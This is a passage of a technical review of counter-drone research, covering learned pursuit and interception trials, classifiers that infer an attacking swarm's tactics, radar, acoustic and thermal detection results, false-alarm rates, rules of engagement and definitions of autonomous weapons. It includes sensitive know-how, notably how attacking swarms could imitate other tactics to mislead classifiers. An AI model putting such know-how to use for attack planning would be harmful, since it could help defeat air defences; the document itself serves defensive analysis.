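In the earlier experiment by Gavin and colleagues, a real drone pursued a simulated evader in an arena measuring 8 by 8 by 5 metres. A motion-capture system of fixed cameras around the arena measured the drone's exact position. The drone flew for 28 seconds without crashing and made seven catches. This shows that the policy could control a real aircraft at speed, but there was only one flight and no count of failed attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

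The main weakness appeared in simulation. The table shows the share of 10,000 runs in a much larger arena (40 by 40 by 14 metres) that ended in a catch within ten seconds.

| Pursuer | Hovering target | Scripted dodging target | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Proportional-navigation variant | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Learned policy | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

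The learned policy was best only against the kind of opponent it had trained with. It caught a motionless drone about one time in five, because the evader in its training had always fled. However, in a smaller simulated arena the same size as the real one, it beat both formulas against both moving targets, largely because the formulas did not account for the walls and the drones they controlled crashed.

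This is a serious problem for defenders, who cannot choose their attackers, but it may be fairly easy to fix. Sánchez Roncero's group saw a milder version in simulation and restored the pursuer's performance by ensuring that it practised against hovering targets.

### Two real drones

Tang and colleagues tested both policies on real drones, each running its policy on an onboard computer, in a 6 by 6 by 2 metre arena. All ten flights ended without a crash. The pursuer kept the evader in view for 64% of the time on average, almost exactly as in simulation. This match slightly overstates how well the policies transferred, because both drones flew more slowly than in simulation and the results varied much more from flight to flight. The researchers had also picked this pair of policies after preliminary flights with several others.

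The contest in *AgilePE* was only about whether the evader stayed in the pursuer's view. Physical contact didn't count as a capture, and training penalised the drones for getting too close, so the paper is better evidence about following a drone than about stopping one. Motion capture supplied both drones' positions, and software calculated whether the evader was inside the pursuer's assumed field of view, so the pursuer didn't have to detect the evader with a camera.

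Sánchez Roncero and colleagues counted captures in 42 flights with drones weighing about 40 grams. The drones carried no capture device, so a capture meant that the centres of the pursuer and its target came within 15 centimetres of each other. They were typically closing at less than one metre a second, because the reward discouraged hard impacts. The main pursuer made 27 captures in 31 flights, succeeding in 17 of 18 against hovering, scripted or hand-flown targets and 10 of 13 against learned evaders. In each of the three failures against learned evaders, one of the drones left the arena. The matching evader escaped in 8 of 11 flights against other pursuers, but the main pursuer caught it in all five of their flights together.

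These results are hard to compare with those of other laboratories, which measure different things. *MADR* (2025) also used two small drones, and the better of its two pursuit policies achieved capture for an average of 26.4% of each three-minute flight, compared with 11.6% for the other. *AgilePE* also reports a share of time, but it counts time with the evader in view, which is much easier to achieve than staying close enough to capture it.

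Motion capture also removes the need to find the target, one of the hardest parts of interception. The defending drone in *Project SCOUT* (2026) had to track a hand-flown intruder visually in an indoor space of about 20 by 40 metres. Its task was to stay between the intruder and a protected area, not to catch the intruder. The researchers reported no success rate because the outcome depended on the human pilot and safety interventions.

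### Outdoors

van Hamersveld and colleagues came closest to a real interception, with a small fixed-wing aircraft that followed its target by camera over a Dutch airfield. Seeing the target was the first thing to go wrong. The detection software was less reliable than they had expected, especially from behind, where a thin aircraft almost disappears against a cluttered background. When an attempt failed, they couldn't tell whether the camera or the policy was at fault.

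They separated the two by drawing an imaginary target into the interceptor's camera data. The aircraft and the wind were real, but detection was perfect. The interceptor hit a stationary target in five of six attempts and a moving one in four of eight. In two of the other four, it passed 5.6 and 7.3 metres from the target, outside the three-metre limit for a hit. The remaining two ended early because the interceptor was steering away, probably after a bad estimate of the target's distance.

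The researchers then tested the policy against a real aircraft, which flew a rectangular course while its pilot swerved to avoid the interceptor. A pilot on the ground aimed the interceptor at the target and switched the policy on after a detection, so the policy never had to search. The researchers count three interceptions in six attempts. On the first attempt, the software locked onto a bird or another aircraft. The people watching the video also mistook it for the target, and the policy pursued it normally.

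In all three successful attempts, the pilots took over before impact to prevent a collision. The researchers used the target's size in the video to estimate distances of about 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, though the aircraft probably came closer than the two larger figures suggest. None of these is clearly a hit by the three-metre limit of the earlier tests. The results show that a learned policy can steer a real interceptor to within a few metres of a dodging aircraft, but not that it would have stopped one. With only six attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The target flew at an estimated 54 km/h, roughly a third of the cruising speed of Ukraine's long-range drones.

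### Several real interceptors together

Very few studies have flown a team of real interceptors, and those did so slowly or in small spaces. In *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion* (2024), several real drones carried out a learned team pursuit, but Sánchez Roncero and colleagues point out that the evader was virtual and the pursuers flew at no more than one metre a second. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) uses three real pursuers and two real evaders. The evaders move at 0.6 metres a second, slower than a person walking, and the pursuers at 0.3, so the pursuers have to cooperate. A central computer works out every move from motion-capture data.

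Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) flew the most realistic team in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*. Two pursuers chased one evader outdoors among obstacles, without motion capture or a central computer. Each pursuer ran its own copy of the policy and sensed obstacles with an onboard laser scanner. The pursuers shared their positions and speeds by radio, so they didn't have to detect each other, but this would leave them exposed to jamming. The chase stayed inside a nine-metre virtual boundary, a space that a drone flying at 150 km/h would cross in less than half a second.

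## Recognising an attacking swarm's tactics

Gavin and colleagues' learned pursuer was good at catching drones that had learned to flee, but bad at catching ones that hovered. Defenders could choose a suitable controller if they knew which kind of opponent they faced. Tactic classification software is meant to tell them by inferring an attacking swarm's method from its movements. It assumes that the drones are hostile, which is a separate question.

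Defenders need to know how attackers react to them before choosing, as a group, between herding and interception. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer et al., 2026) describes a method called StringNet, in which defending drones surround a swarm and herd it away from a protected area. This works on attackers that keep clear of the defenders. Attackers willing to risk a collision would fly straight through, so a later version of the method intercepts them instead.

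### Two questions, four tactics

The main experiments come from the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university. In *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify a simulated swarm by whether the attackers communicate and whether they steer towards an intercept point, as in proportional navigation, or towards the target's current position. Combining these two distinctions gives four tactics.

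| | Steer at the target's current position | Steer to an intercept point |
|---|---|---|
| **No communication:** attackers go for the nearest target | Greedy | Greedy+ |
| **Communication:** attackers divide the targets among themselves | Auction | Auction+ |

The targets are the defending drones, which carry no weapons and are there to give the attackers something to react to. Each flies on its own random, constant heading at no more than 40% of the attackers' speed. An attacker destroys a defender by getting close enough to it.

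The first attribute is called "communication", but it only shows whether the attackers divide up their targets, because the network receives no data on radio traffic. Peltier and colleagues point out that drones could divide up targets without communicating if each one knew the whole situation and ran the same calculation. Haider and Schmidt warned that movement alone doesn't show how drones coordinate. Whether the drones are communicating may not matter to a commander choosing where to send interceptors, but it certainly would to one deciding whether to jam the swarm's radio links.

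The researchers simulated 4,800 engagements between ten attackers and ten defenders, with each tactic appearing equally often, and kept 1,200 for testing. Engagements lasted 133 time steps on average. From the attackers' positions and velocities over the first 20 steps, the best networks identified the tactic correctly 97% of the time. This is early enough to be useful, because according to the study's equations of motion, the attackers have covered only about a fifth of the distance to the defenders by then. Nearly tripling the observation time to 58 steps improved accuracy by less than four percentage points.

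Almost all the useful information came from velocity, and leaving out the positions made no difference to the results. This makes sense, because a swarm that divides its targets fans out early, and a drone steering to an intercept point heads for a point ahead of its target rather than at it. The pattern is too complicated for a method as simple as logistic regression, which weighs each input and adds up the results. It got 32% right, barely better than guessing, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, got 84%.

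### What 80% accuracy means

Accuracy dropped to about 80% when the researchers added heavy noise to the measurements. Someone guessing among four equally common tactics is right 25% of the time, and someone guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question is right 50% of the time, so 80% is a better result on the first task than on the second. To compare the two, Peltier and colleagues use a normalised error:

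(1 − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy of guessing)

Normalised error is zero for perfect classification and 100% for guessing. With four tactics, 80% accuracy gives 0.20 / 0.75, or about 27%. The same accuracy on a yes-or-no question would give 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. The original 97% accuracy on the four tactics gives 4%, so the noise made the error almost seven times as large. The noise mainly reduced accuracy on the question about steering. Dividing up targets sends drones in clearly different directions, but the two ways of steering produce similar courses, and noise easily hides the difference.

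At the 50% noise level, the typical error in each velocity component was half an attacker's top speed, and the typical position error along each axis was half the initial separation. These errors are large, but they were random and independent at every step, so averaging 58 readings shrinks them by a factor of more than seven. A real radar can be wrong in the same direction for many readings in a row, or lose a drone altogether, and averaging doesn't help with either.

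Two other conditions made the noise test easier. The networks used the longer window of 58 steps, and the researchers trained a separate network for each noise level, from 0 to 50. The 80% result therefore came from a network trained on the same noise level used in the test, which a defender would seldom know in advance.

Accuracy stayed about the same or improved as the swarms grew from 10 to 100 drones, probably because more drones provide more evidence. However, the researchers generated new engagements for each swarm size and always matched the number of defenders to the number of attackers. The results therefore show that the method works for a hundred drones when it trains on a hundred, but not whether a network trained on ten attackers could classify a hundred. The follow-up study left changes in the number of attackers for later work.

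### Fewer defenders and different movements

The follow-up, *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs* (Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues, 2025), examined what happens when the real engagement differs from the training. It first varied the number of defenders from 1 to 15 against ten attackers. A single network trained on all these cases achieved between 75% and 94% accuracy with only two to five defenders, or a normalised error between 33% and 8%. Adding defenders beyond ten did not improve accuracy further, since each attacker chases only one target at a time.

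The combined network also outperformed networks that were each trained on a single number of defenders. The researchers attribute this to its more varied training, which is surely part of the explanation. But it also trained on fifteen times as many engagements (43,200 compared with 2,880), and more examples usually help a network even when they are all of the same kind. The researchers themselves got a better network by adding engagements to another of their training sets. A fair comparison would train each specialised network on 43,200 engagements.

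A second experiment varied how the defenders moved. The network trained on all five types of movement was over 90% accurate for every type except flying straight at the attackers. This exception arises because, when a target comes directly towards an attacker, its current position and the best intercept point lie in the same direction, so both ways of steering produce the same course. Defenders that all fly the same way also stay bunched together, which makes it harder to see whether the attackers have divided them up. This is a limitation, because defenders short of time might well want to fly straight at the attackers.

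### Making attackers reveal their tactic

If some defender movements provoke more informative reactions than others, the defenders can choose those movements. Peltier and colleagues treated this choice as an optimisation problem. A planner starts with a set of flight paths for the defenders and simulates the attack four times, once for each tactic. The trained network then estimates the probability of every tactic from the attackers' movements in each simulation. The planner adds up the percentages assigned to the correct tactic in the four simulations, for a maximum score of 400. It then adjusts the paths to raise the score, within limits on speed, acceleration, separation and airspace. A single set of paths has to work for all four tactics because the defenders don't yet know which one they face.

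In one example, this raised the score by 22%. With a better-trained network, the planner reached 399 out of 400. Paths that spread the defenders widely were usually the best starting points. Restricting the defenders' airspace can also keep them out of range of the attackers' weapons, so no defenders have to be sacrificed to identify the attackers' tactics.

The researchers then looked for the smallest number of defenders that could achieve a score of 390. At that score, none of the four correct answers can have a probability below 90%, since the other three cannot exceed 100% each. They treat this as a guarantee of 90% accuracy, which is too strong a claim because the score measures the network's confidence during one simulated engagement, from one set of starting positions. A 90% success rate would have to be measured over many different engagements. The chosen movements may also suit only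 the network used in choosing them, and Peltier and colleagues suggest testing them with other networks.

An independent experiment supports the general idea. In *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies*, Bachoumas and Artemiadis (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a robot to identify a swarm's leader by driving in among its members. After training with swarms of 15, it found the leader in 75.8% of simulated trials with swarms of 19, and in 70.7% when those swarms also moved faster. A random guess would be right about 5% of the time, so 75.8% accuracy corresponds to a normalised error of about 26%, close to that of 80% accuracy with four tactics. The policy also worked on small wheeled robots, with one prober and a swarm of seven. In the trial shown in most detail, motion capture supplied every position, the robots moved at no more than 0.3 metres a second, and identification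 took up to 100 seconds, far more time than there would be with drones.

Provocation has two weaknesses. One is that the planner needs an accurate simulation of how attackers react, and optimisation tends to exploit the simulation's errors. Walton and colleagues found an example in a related problem. Their simplest model tracked each defender's chance of survival but let defenders that were almost certainly destroyed go on repelling attackers. The planner built its defence around these defenders, and the model badly overestimated the protection they gave. Peltier's simulation avoids this mistake by removing destroyed defenders, but an error in how its simulated attackers choose targets could similarly mislead its planner.

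The other weakness is that attackers must notice the defenders. Defenders cannot shepherd Allen's simulated intruders, which never see them, or a Shahed on a preset route. Still, a failure to react would suggest that the defence faces a salvo on fixed routes rather than a swarm. Peltier's classifier can't identify such a salvo, because all four tactics it recognises involve chasing defenders. Recognising the tactics of attackers heading for a power station would require a different set of tactics and a new network.

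### Ten real engagements

All the training and test data in both studies came from a two-dimensional simulation. Peltier and colleagues found no suitable public collection of real data. They obtained records from a swarm competition between US military academies, but concluded that these had little value for the study. The competition had produced only about ten engagements, and vehicle failures and communication problems complicated even those.

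Ten engagements would be far too few to establish a classifier's accuracy. Even one that identified the tactic correctly in all ten could have a true accuracy as low as 69%. Recording more drone attacks would only partly solve the problem, because somebody also has to label each recording with the tactic used, and in a war usually only the attackers know it. Exercises with friendly swarms seem the most practical source of labelled recordings.

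The shortage also affects related research on the intentions of military aircraft. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) reports that each study uses its own simulated data, with different measurements and definitions, which makes the results hard to compare.

The simulation also assumes that the defence has complete tracks of all the attackers and never confuses one with another. Real tracking software is most likely to mix drones up when they fly close together or cross paths. A swap could look like two sudden turns that neither drone made. Because the classifier relies on changes in velocity, swaps may reduce its accuracy more than ordinary noise does.

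Finally, the test engagements used the same four algorithms as the training engagements, and real drones might divide up their targets by some other rule. *AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for single drones, gives an idea of how much this could matter. It simulated five missions, each flown in several ways, and tested software on ways of flying that were not in its training data. The best system, which combined radar tracks with a camera image, identified the right mission 71.6% of the time. It was therefore wrong 28.4% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing, which gives a normalised error of about 36%.

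Accuracy varied widely between missions. The system recognised 94% of strikes but only 24% of probes, in which a drone tests a boundary without committing to an attack. The best system using radar tracks alone recognised 3% of probes. The combined system also did much worse early in a track. On a score out of 100 that counts all five missions equally, it got 44 with the first quarter of the track and 70 with the complete track. These figures are a good reason to expect Peltier's 97% to fall, but we can't use them to predict how far, because missions are not the same thing as swarm tactics.

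### Swarms that change or mix tactics

Both Peltier studies assume that all the attackers use one tactic throughout. If attackers can switch, the defence faces a trade-off, because accumulating evidence makes a classifier more accurate but slower to detect a switch. Suppose each period of observation favours the true tactic by four to one. After five periods, the odds are 1,024 to one. If the swarm then switches, it takes another five periods just to bring the odds back to even.

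Bhutia and colleagues have a remedy for a similar problem with single aircraft. Their software measures how strongly the latest evidence disagrees with the evidence it has accumulated. If the disagreement passes a threshold, the software discards the old evidence and starts again. This should work well against a single genuine switch in tactics. But an attacker that knew the rule could keep changing its behaviour briefly so that the defence never accumulated enough evidence to identify its tactics confidently.

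A swarm's tactics are harder to recognise when it uses more than one at once. Walton and colleagues cite work in which defenders sort a splitting swarm into groups and reassign themselves to match. Sorting by position makes sense when the groups separate, but it wouldn't reveal two tactics within one tight formation. Peltier and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that recognise group activities, such as those used on tracking data from basketball games, but they leave both the switching and mixing of tactics to future work.

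### Attackers that imitate another tactic

A swarm could also deliberately imitate another kind of swarm, which neither Peltier study tests. An Auction swarm can imitate a Greedy one by sending every drone towards the nearest target for a while. A swarm that cannot coordinate would find it much harder to imitate an Auction swarm, unless its crews had divided up the targets before launch. The easier disguise is also more dangerous for the defenders, because they would prepare for a cruder attack than the one they face.

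Attackers would need to imitate another tactic only briefly to mislead the classifier, because it uses just the first 20 steps of an engagement that lasts 133 on average. They are also much faster than the defenders, so they could probably make up for a poor start. The network would also be unable to flag an unfamiliar tactic, because its confidence scores for the four known tactics must always add up to 100%.

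Research on related kinds of deception suggests that a group can disguise its behaviour with little loss of performance. In *An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams*, Zheng, Panerati and colleagues (2019) simulated a group of robots that tries to hide its leader from a neural network observing its movements. They improved the robots' settings and the observing network in turn, much as in self-play, and report that the group still flocked well while making its leader harder to find. In *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (2022), a team spreads out to mislead an observer about how many of its members are going to each goal. Such deception could corrupt target assignment by drawing interceptors to the wrong site.

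Defenders could add imitators to the training data, which would help against the disguises they had anticipated. They could also change how they provoke attackers. Peltier's planner selects the movements that best distinguish the tactics of attackers behaving normally. Against imitators, it should select movements that force an attacker to give up much of its advantage to maintain its disguise. For instance, the defenders could spread so far apart that a swarm imitating Greedy would let most of them escape.

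### When the answer is worth acting on

The value of classifying an attacking swarm's tactic depends on the defence's available responses as well as the classifier's accuracy. Peltier's defenders are unarmed, and the studies end once the network has identified the tactic, so they don't show how much a defence gains from knowing it. As an invented example, suppose a response designed for a specific tactic stops 90% of the attackers if the classification is right and 50% if it is wrong, while a general-purpose response stops 75% whatever the tactic. Acting on the classification is better only if it is right more than 62.5% of the time. A classifier with 80% accuracy would raise the share stopped to 82%, but if attackers could fool it half the time, the share would fall to 70%, and the general-purpose response would be better. If the general-purpose response stopped 85%, acting on the classification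 would make the defence worse even at 80% accuracy.

Allen's game-theoretic method is a general-purpose response. Intruders gain little from a disguise against it, because it plans for their best reply and does not rely on a label they can fake. A direct comparison of the two approaches is most needed on attackers that react to the defenders, which Allen has not yet simulated.

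## Deciding whether a drone is hostile

Deciding whether a drone is hostile is confusing because engineers use "classification" for four different questions: whether an object is a drone, what type it is, whose it is, and whether the people who sent it mean harm. A product advertised as 95% accurate at classification may only be good at telling drones from birds.

A defence can treat a civilian or allied aircraft as a threat. In September 2025, Danish soldiers fired 43 shots at a supposed drone that may have been a passenger plane, according to sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026). A German frigate fired two missiles at an American drone in the Red Sea, and both missed, as Sprenger (2024) reports in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*. In Syria, the US shot down an armed Turkish drone that came within 500 metres of American soldiers, according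 to Lee's *US shoots down Turkish drone after it came too close to troops* (2023).

### What each sensor can show

| Sensor | Is it a drone? | What type is it? | Whose is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Flicker from spinning rotors, flight path | Size, number and speed of rotors | Only if the drone carries a tag or transponder |
| Radio receiver | Control and video signals | Signal format | Quirks of a transmitter recorded earlier |
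| Microphone | Rotor or engine noise | Pitch and harmonics | Almost nothing |
| Camera | Shape, heat, flight path | Shape, visible payload | Markings, at close range |

No sensor measures harmful intent. A camera may show a bomb under a drone, and radar may show the drone heading for a fuel depot, but somebody still has to infer the drone's purpose from these facts.

The flicker that radar picks up is called micro-Doppler. Motion towards or away from a radar shifts the frequency of the echo. Spinning rotors add rapid shifts, while a bird's wings beat more slowly and produce a different pattern. In *AirGuard*, Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated echoes to use this difference. When trained only on four-rotor drones, it recognised 67% of echoes from a six-rotor drone and 4.5% of those from an air taxi. So the network had learned what four-rotor drones look like, not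 the broader difference between rotors and wings.

### Results in new conditions

In *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026) tested a sound detector on real recordings, with its threshold set so that 1% of one-second background clips would trigger a false alarm. It caught about 92% of drone clips when the microphones and drone models were familiar. Across five collections recorded by other people, it caught 82.5% on average and 66% in the hardest one.

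Distance mattered more, with the detector identifying 99% of clips from drones within 50 metres, 52% at 100 to 150 metres, and under 3% at 150 to 200 metres. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 150 metres in 3.6 seconds, although a Shahed is much louder than the small drones tested and might be detected from farther away. A 1% false-alarm rate means about 36 false alarms an hour, unless software merges or filters them. Washing machines, chainsaws and insects caused the most false alarms.

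Thermal cameras did worse. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) compared seven detectors on real video. Even the one that missed the fewest drones missed 42%, and more than a third of its detections were false. Another detector, with only 3% false detections, missed 54% of drones overall, including 22% of those against open sky and 68% of those in urban scenes. These figures count each video frame separately, so a drone missed in one frame may be found in the next.

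The more cautious detector's performance also depended heavily on the camera. When two cameras filmed the same flights from different viewpoints, the detector missed 60% of the drones in one camera's footage and 93% in the other's. It missed 99.9% in false-colour footage filmed from another drone. Lenhard and colleagues found that the choice of training data affected performance more than the choice of detector did.

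Birds are hard to tell from drones mainly at long range, where both can be a few dark pixels. Luesutthiviboon, de Croon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving visual differentiation of drones and birds in aerial surveillance*, filmed 100 clips of each at two former Dutch air bases. They gave a network the object's appearance, speed, acceleration, rate of turning and how winding its path was. Adding the motion data improved accuracy per frame by up to 22% for small, fast-moving objects. Over complete tracks, the gain was 4%. The drones mostly flew straight while the birds wandered, but hand-flown drones in an older dataset took more winding paths. The difference therefore depends partly on the use of autopilots, and a pilot could deliberately reduce it.

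Some high scores come from flawed testing. Researchers often cut a few long radio recordings into thousands of short segments and shuffle these between the training and test sets. The software can then learn to recognise each recording, with its particular background interference, rather than the drone. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) measured the effect on DroneRF, a public collection. With shuffled segments, software told two drone models apart with a score of 0.74 out of 1. When Shulman kept whole recordings out of the training set, the score fell to 0.46, no better than guessing.

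The score for detecting whether any drone was present barely changed, but DroneRF has only one recording without a drone, so Shulman couldn't use separate background recordings for training and testing. The 0.46 is imprecise because there were only four recordings of each of the two models, but it is still much better evidence than the 0.74.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a defence follows 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile and the rest are birds, aircraft and harmless drones. The classifier flags 95% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On average, it flags 9.5 hostile tracks and 19.8 harmless ones, so only about a third of its alarms are right.

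In general, if *b* is the share of tracks that are hostile (the base rate), *d* the share of hostile tracks flagged and *f* the share of harmless tracks flagged, the share of alarms that are right is

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The classifier correctly classifies 98% of tracks, but a program that called every track harmless would be correct for 99%. The classifier is useful as a filter because it reduces 1,000 tracks to 29 that deserve a closer look, and a track it doesn't flag has only about a one in 2,000 chance of being hostile. But if its alarms triggered weapons automatically, the defence would fire at two harmless objects for every hostile one.

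In a mass raid, the same classifier's alarms are much more reliable. If 500 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, 98% of the alarms are correct. Crews that have learned to distrust the alarms on quiet nights may therefore react too slowly during a raid. If they learn to trust the alarms during raids, they may later shoot at an airliner.

Published results can hide this effect because test sets usually contain many drones. The radar in *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) detected 87% of drones overall and 60% of the smallest model, and 81% of its drone alarms were correct. If the test had only two classes, drone and other, these figures and the overall accuracy of 86% imply that about 42% of the samples were drones and that the radar wrongly flagged about 15% of the rest. If drones made up 1% of samples and the error rates stayed the same, only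 about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. If a defence requires two classifiers as good as the one in the example to agree, and their errors are independent, it will produce, on average, about nine correct alarms and 0.4 false ones. But errors often have a common cause. For example, a large bird gliding in a straight line might fool both a radar and a camera. Combining sensors is also hard. In *NATO launches data challenge to counter drone threats* (2026), NCIA offered €100,000 in prizes for software that does it and called the task "a major technical challenge".

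### Friend or foe

Military aircraft commonly identify themselves through a system called identification friend or foe. The defence transmits a coded challenge, and a transponder on the aircraft returns a coded reply. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, and many small or civilian drones don't carry one that can answer.

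Researchers are looking for substitutes for coded radio replies that would suit cheap drones. Yerushalimov, Vovchuk and colleagues (2026), in *μDopplerTag*, put stickers on rotor blades to give the radar echo a recognisable pattern. This needs no radio, but an enemy who captured a drone could copy its stickers, whereas a good coded reply changes each time. Small manufacturing differences between transmitters may also help identify drones. *A Multi-Scenario UAV RF Dataset with Real-World Acquisition and Signal Processing Benchmarking* (2026) covers 26 drones of eight models so that researchers can try to recognise individual drones by their signals. This could identify a drone that the defence has recorded before, but would not help establish who owns a new one.

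For the rest, defenders depend on information from outside the sensors, such as flight plans, agreed corridors and a call to a neighbouring unit.

### Intent as a label and intent in the rules

Software that reports a drone's "intent" usually classifies the shape of its flight. In *AeroIntent*, the simulated benchmark of five missions, Chen and colleagues labelled each flight with the mission of the program that generated it. Every program flew with the same 15 combinations of airframe and payload, so a fifth of the "strike" flights carried no payload, and three-fifths of the "transit" flights carried a bomb, a gun or a missile. This is a reasonable way to test whether software can recognise a flight pattern, but the label "strike" doesn't show that a drone can hurt anyone.

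Bhutia and colleagues also consider the type of aircraft. Their software classifies a target as hostile if it behaves as if attacking and belongs to one of the two more threatening groups of aircraft, such as fighters and military helicopters. A target is non-hostile if it is not behaving that way and belongs to one of the two less threatening groups. An airliner on an attack path fits neither definition. This gap would be serious for small drones, because a civilian model can carry a grenade.

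The US Standing Rules of Engagement define a *hostile act* as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property they are assigned to protect. *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent use of force against any of these. Either permits force in self-defence. A commander judges hostile intent from everything known at the time, including ignored warnings and intelligence reports, and is accountable for that judgement. A classifier output such as "strike, 94%" is at most one piece of evidence of hostile intent.

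In war, once a competent authority has declared an enemy force hostile, US troops may attack it without waiting for it to commit a hostile act or show hostile intent. They then mainly need to determine whose drone it is. In peacetime, or near the forces of a country that is not a party to the war, the threat the drone poses matters much more.

People disagree about what counts as hostile intent even when no software is involved. *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016), a report from a Harvard Law School clinic, criticises the US rule as too subjective and its definition of "imminent" as too broad. Gaston (2017) found that most European countries base soldiers' self-defence on domestic law, which can limit their response to ambiguous threats if it is read very narrowly. Two allied crews could therefore see the same track and agree on the probability of an attack, but have different permission to fire.

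Policy can also change whether a drone counts as a threat, even if the drone behaves the same way. The US Department of War now counts unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility as a threat, and lets commanders judge threats by the "totality of circumstances".

### The claim to recognise six intentions

In *DroneShield-AI*, Bayizere (2026) presents software meant to sort flights into six classes: civilian delivery, aerial photography, perimeter surveillance, area reconnaissance, attack and swarm coordination. Bayizere trained and tested this part of the system only on simulated flights. He compared the harmless simulated flights with 600 real aircraft tracks, but had no real attacks to compare with the simulated ones.

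The simulated classes follow movement patterns that Bayizere specified. For example, an attacker flies fast and straight and then descends rapidly, while a delivery drone hovers, descends and climbs again. A high score mainly shows that the network can recognise these patterns. In the revised version of the paper, the network identified 94.9% of 30-second flight segments correctly. A simple classifier using eight summary statistics got 89.9% on the same segments, and up to 100% on complete flights, so most of the network's success comes from how different the simulated classes are.

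When several conditions changed at once, accuracy fell to between 60% and 62%. The paper gives the chance level as 25%, which suggests that the test covered four classes rather than all six. With four classes, the normalised error would have risen from about 7% to just over 50%. The network still outperformed the simple classifier under such changes, but a network this unreliable in an unfamiliar simulation is far from able to recognise intentions in a war.

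The paper's abstract still gives 96.1% detection accuracy with all sensors combined. The revision withdraws this figure because the radio, sound and image data came from separate collections, with no shared events on which to test a combined decision. Bayizere also found that when three detectors reported no drone, the system produced a threat score of 0.68, rated "critical" on its scale, because the software treated confidence that there was no drone as evidence of one. Bayizere fixed the error, disclosed it along with the unfavourable comparisons, and concluded that the project now needs field recordings more than further programming.

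### Four difficult drones

A stray hobby drone near a base may circle, hover and come back, much like a drone on reconnaissance. Defenders can't rule out a military drone by its model, because armies fly the same ones. If the drone has a radio link, they may be able to locate the pilot and ask what it is doing there. Even a drone flown without harmful intent can be dangerous, because it can crash into something if it loses its control link. In December 2025, Turkey shot down a drone that had lost its control link, as Yaylali (2025) describes in *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone*.

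A **decoy** is sent with hostile intent but carries no warhead. Software that labels its flight a strike has recognised the pattern correctly, and in war the defenders may shoot the decoy down. But it should have a low value *V* in the target-assignment formula, and setting *V* requires estimating the drone's payload as well as its allegiance.

A **returning friendly drone** heads for the base and descends, as an attacker would. Its flight path is nearly useless as evidence, so the defence needs a coded reply or an expected arrival time and route. Being lenient towards anything that looks like a returning drone is also dangerous. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) describes preliminary reports which suggested that the drone that killed American troops at Tower 22 in January 2024 may have been mistaken for a returning American one.

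Bayizere's civilian class is meant to protect aircraft such as medical delivery drones, and is modelled on Zipline's deliveries in Rwanda. But a drone that hovers over a trench, drops a grenade and climbs away can leave much the same track as one that lowers a package of blood. A delivery to a hospital next to a barracks can also look like an approach to the barracks. Defenders would learn more from a filed flight plan or a call to the operator than from watching the track for longer.

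## What makes a counter-drone system autonomous

Once a drone is identified as hostile, a person or a program still has to decide whether to attack it. Most definitions call a weapon system autonomous if a program makes that decision, largely regardless of how sophisticated the software is. A gun that automatically fires at the nearest hostile drone is therefore autonomous, while a neural network that only recommends targets to an officer is not.

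### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version read "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the deletion, but it changes little because the new text defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) also points out. So if a command computer picks a target and an interceptor flies to it, no operator has selected the target.

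Under the directive, a **semi-autonomous** weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may find and track potential targets, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. With an **operator-supervised** weapon, software selects the targets while a person watches and can stop the weapon. The directive classes this as autonomous, though people often think of it as only partly so. "Fully autonomous", which the directive does not define, usually means that nobody supervises the weapon once it is active.

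"Automatic" is the hardest of these words to define. The British Ministry of Defence has called a system automated if it can carry out complicated tasks but not make complex decisions, and autonomous if it can decide on a course of action without human oversight. France has used an even narrower test, under which an autonomous weapon can change its own rules of operation. Hardly any counter-drone weapon now in use is autonomous by that test. The British test is hard to apply because it is unclear where a complicated task ends and a complex decision begins. It is more useful to let "automatic" describe how a program reaches its answer, by a simple fixed rule, and "autonomous" describe what people have left it to decide, so that a weapon can be both.

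In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as a certain shape or heat signature. The person therefore doesn't choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the strike will come. A landmine fits this definition, but the US directive excludes mines.

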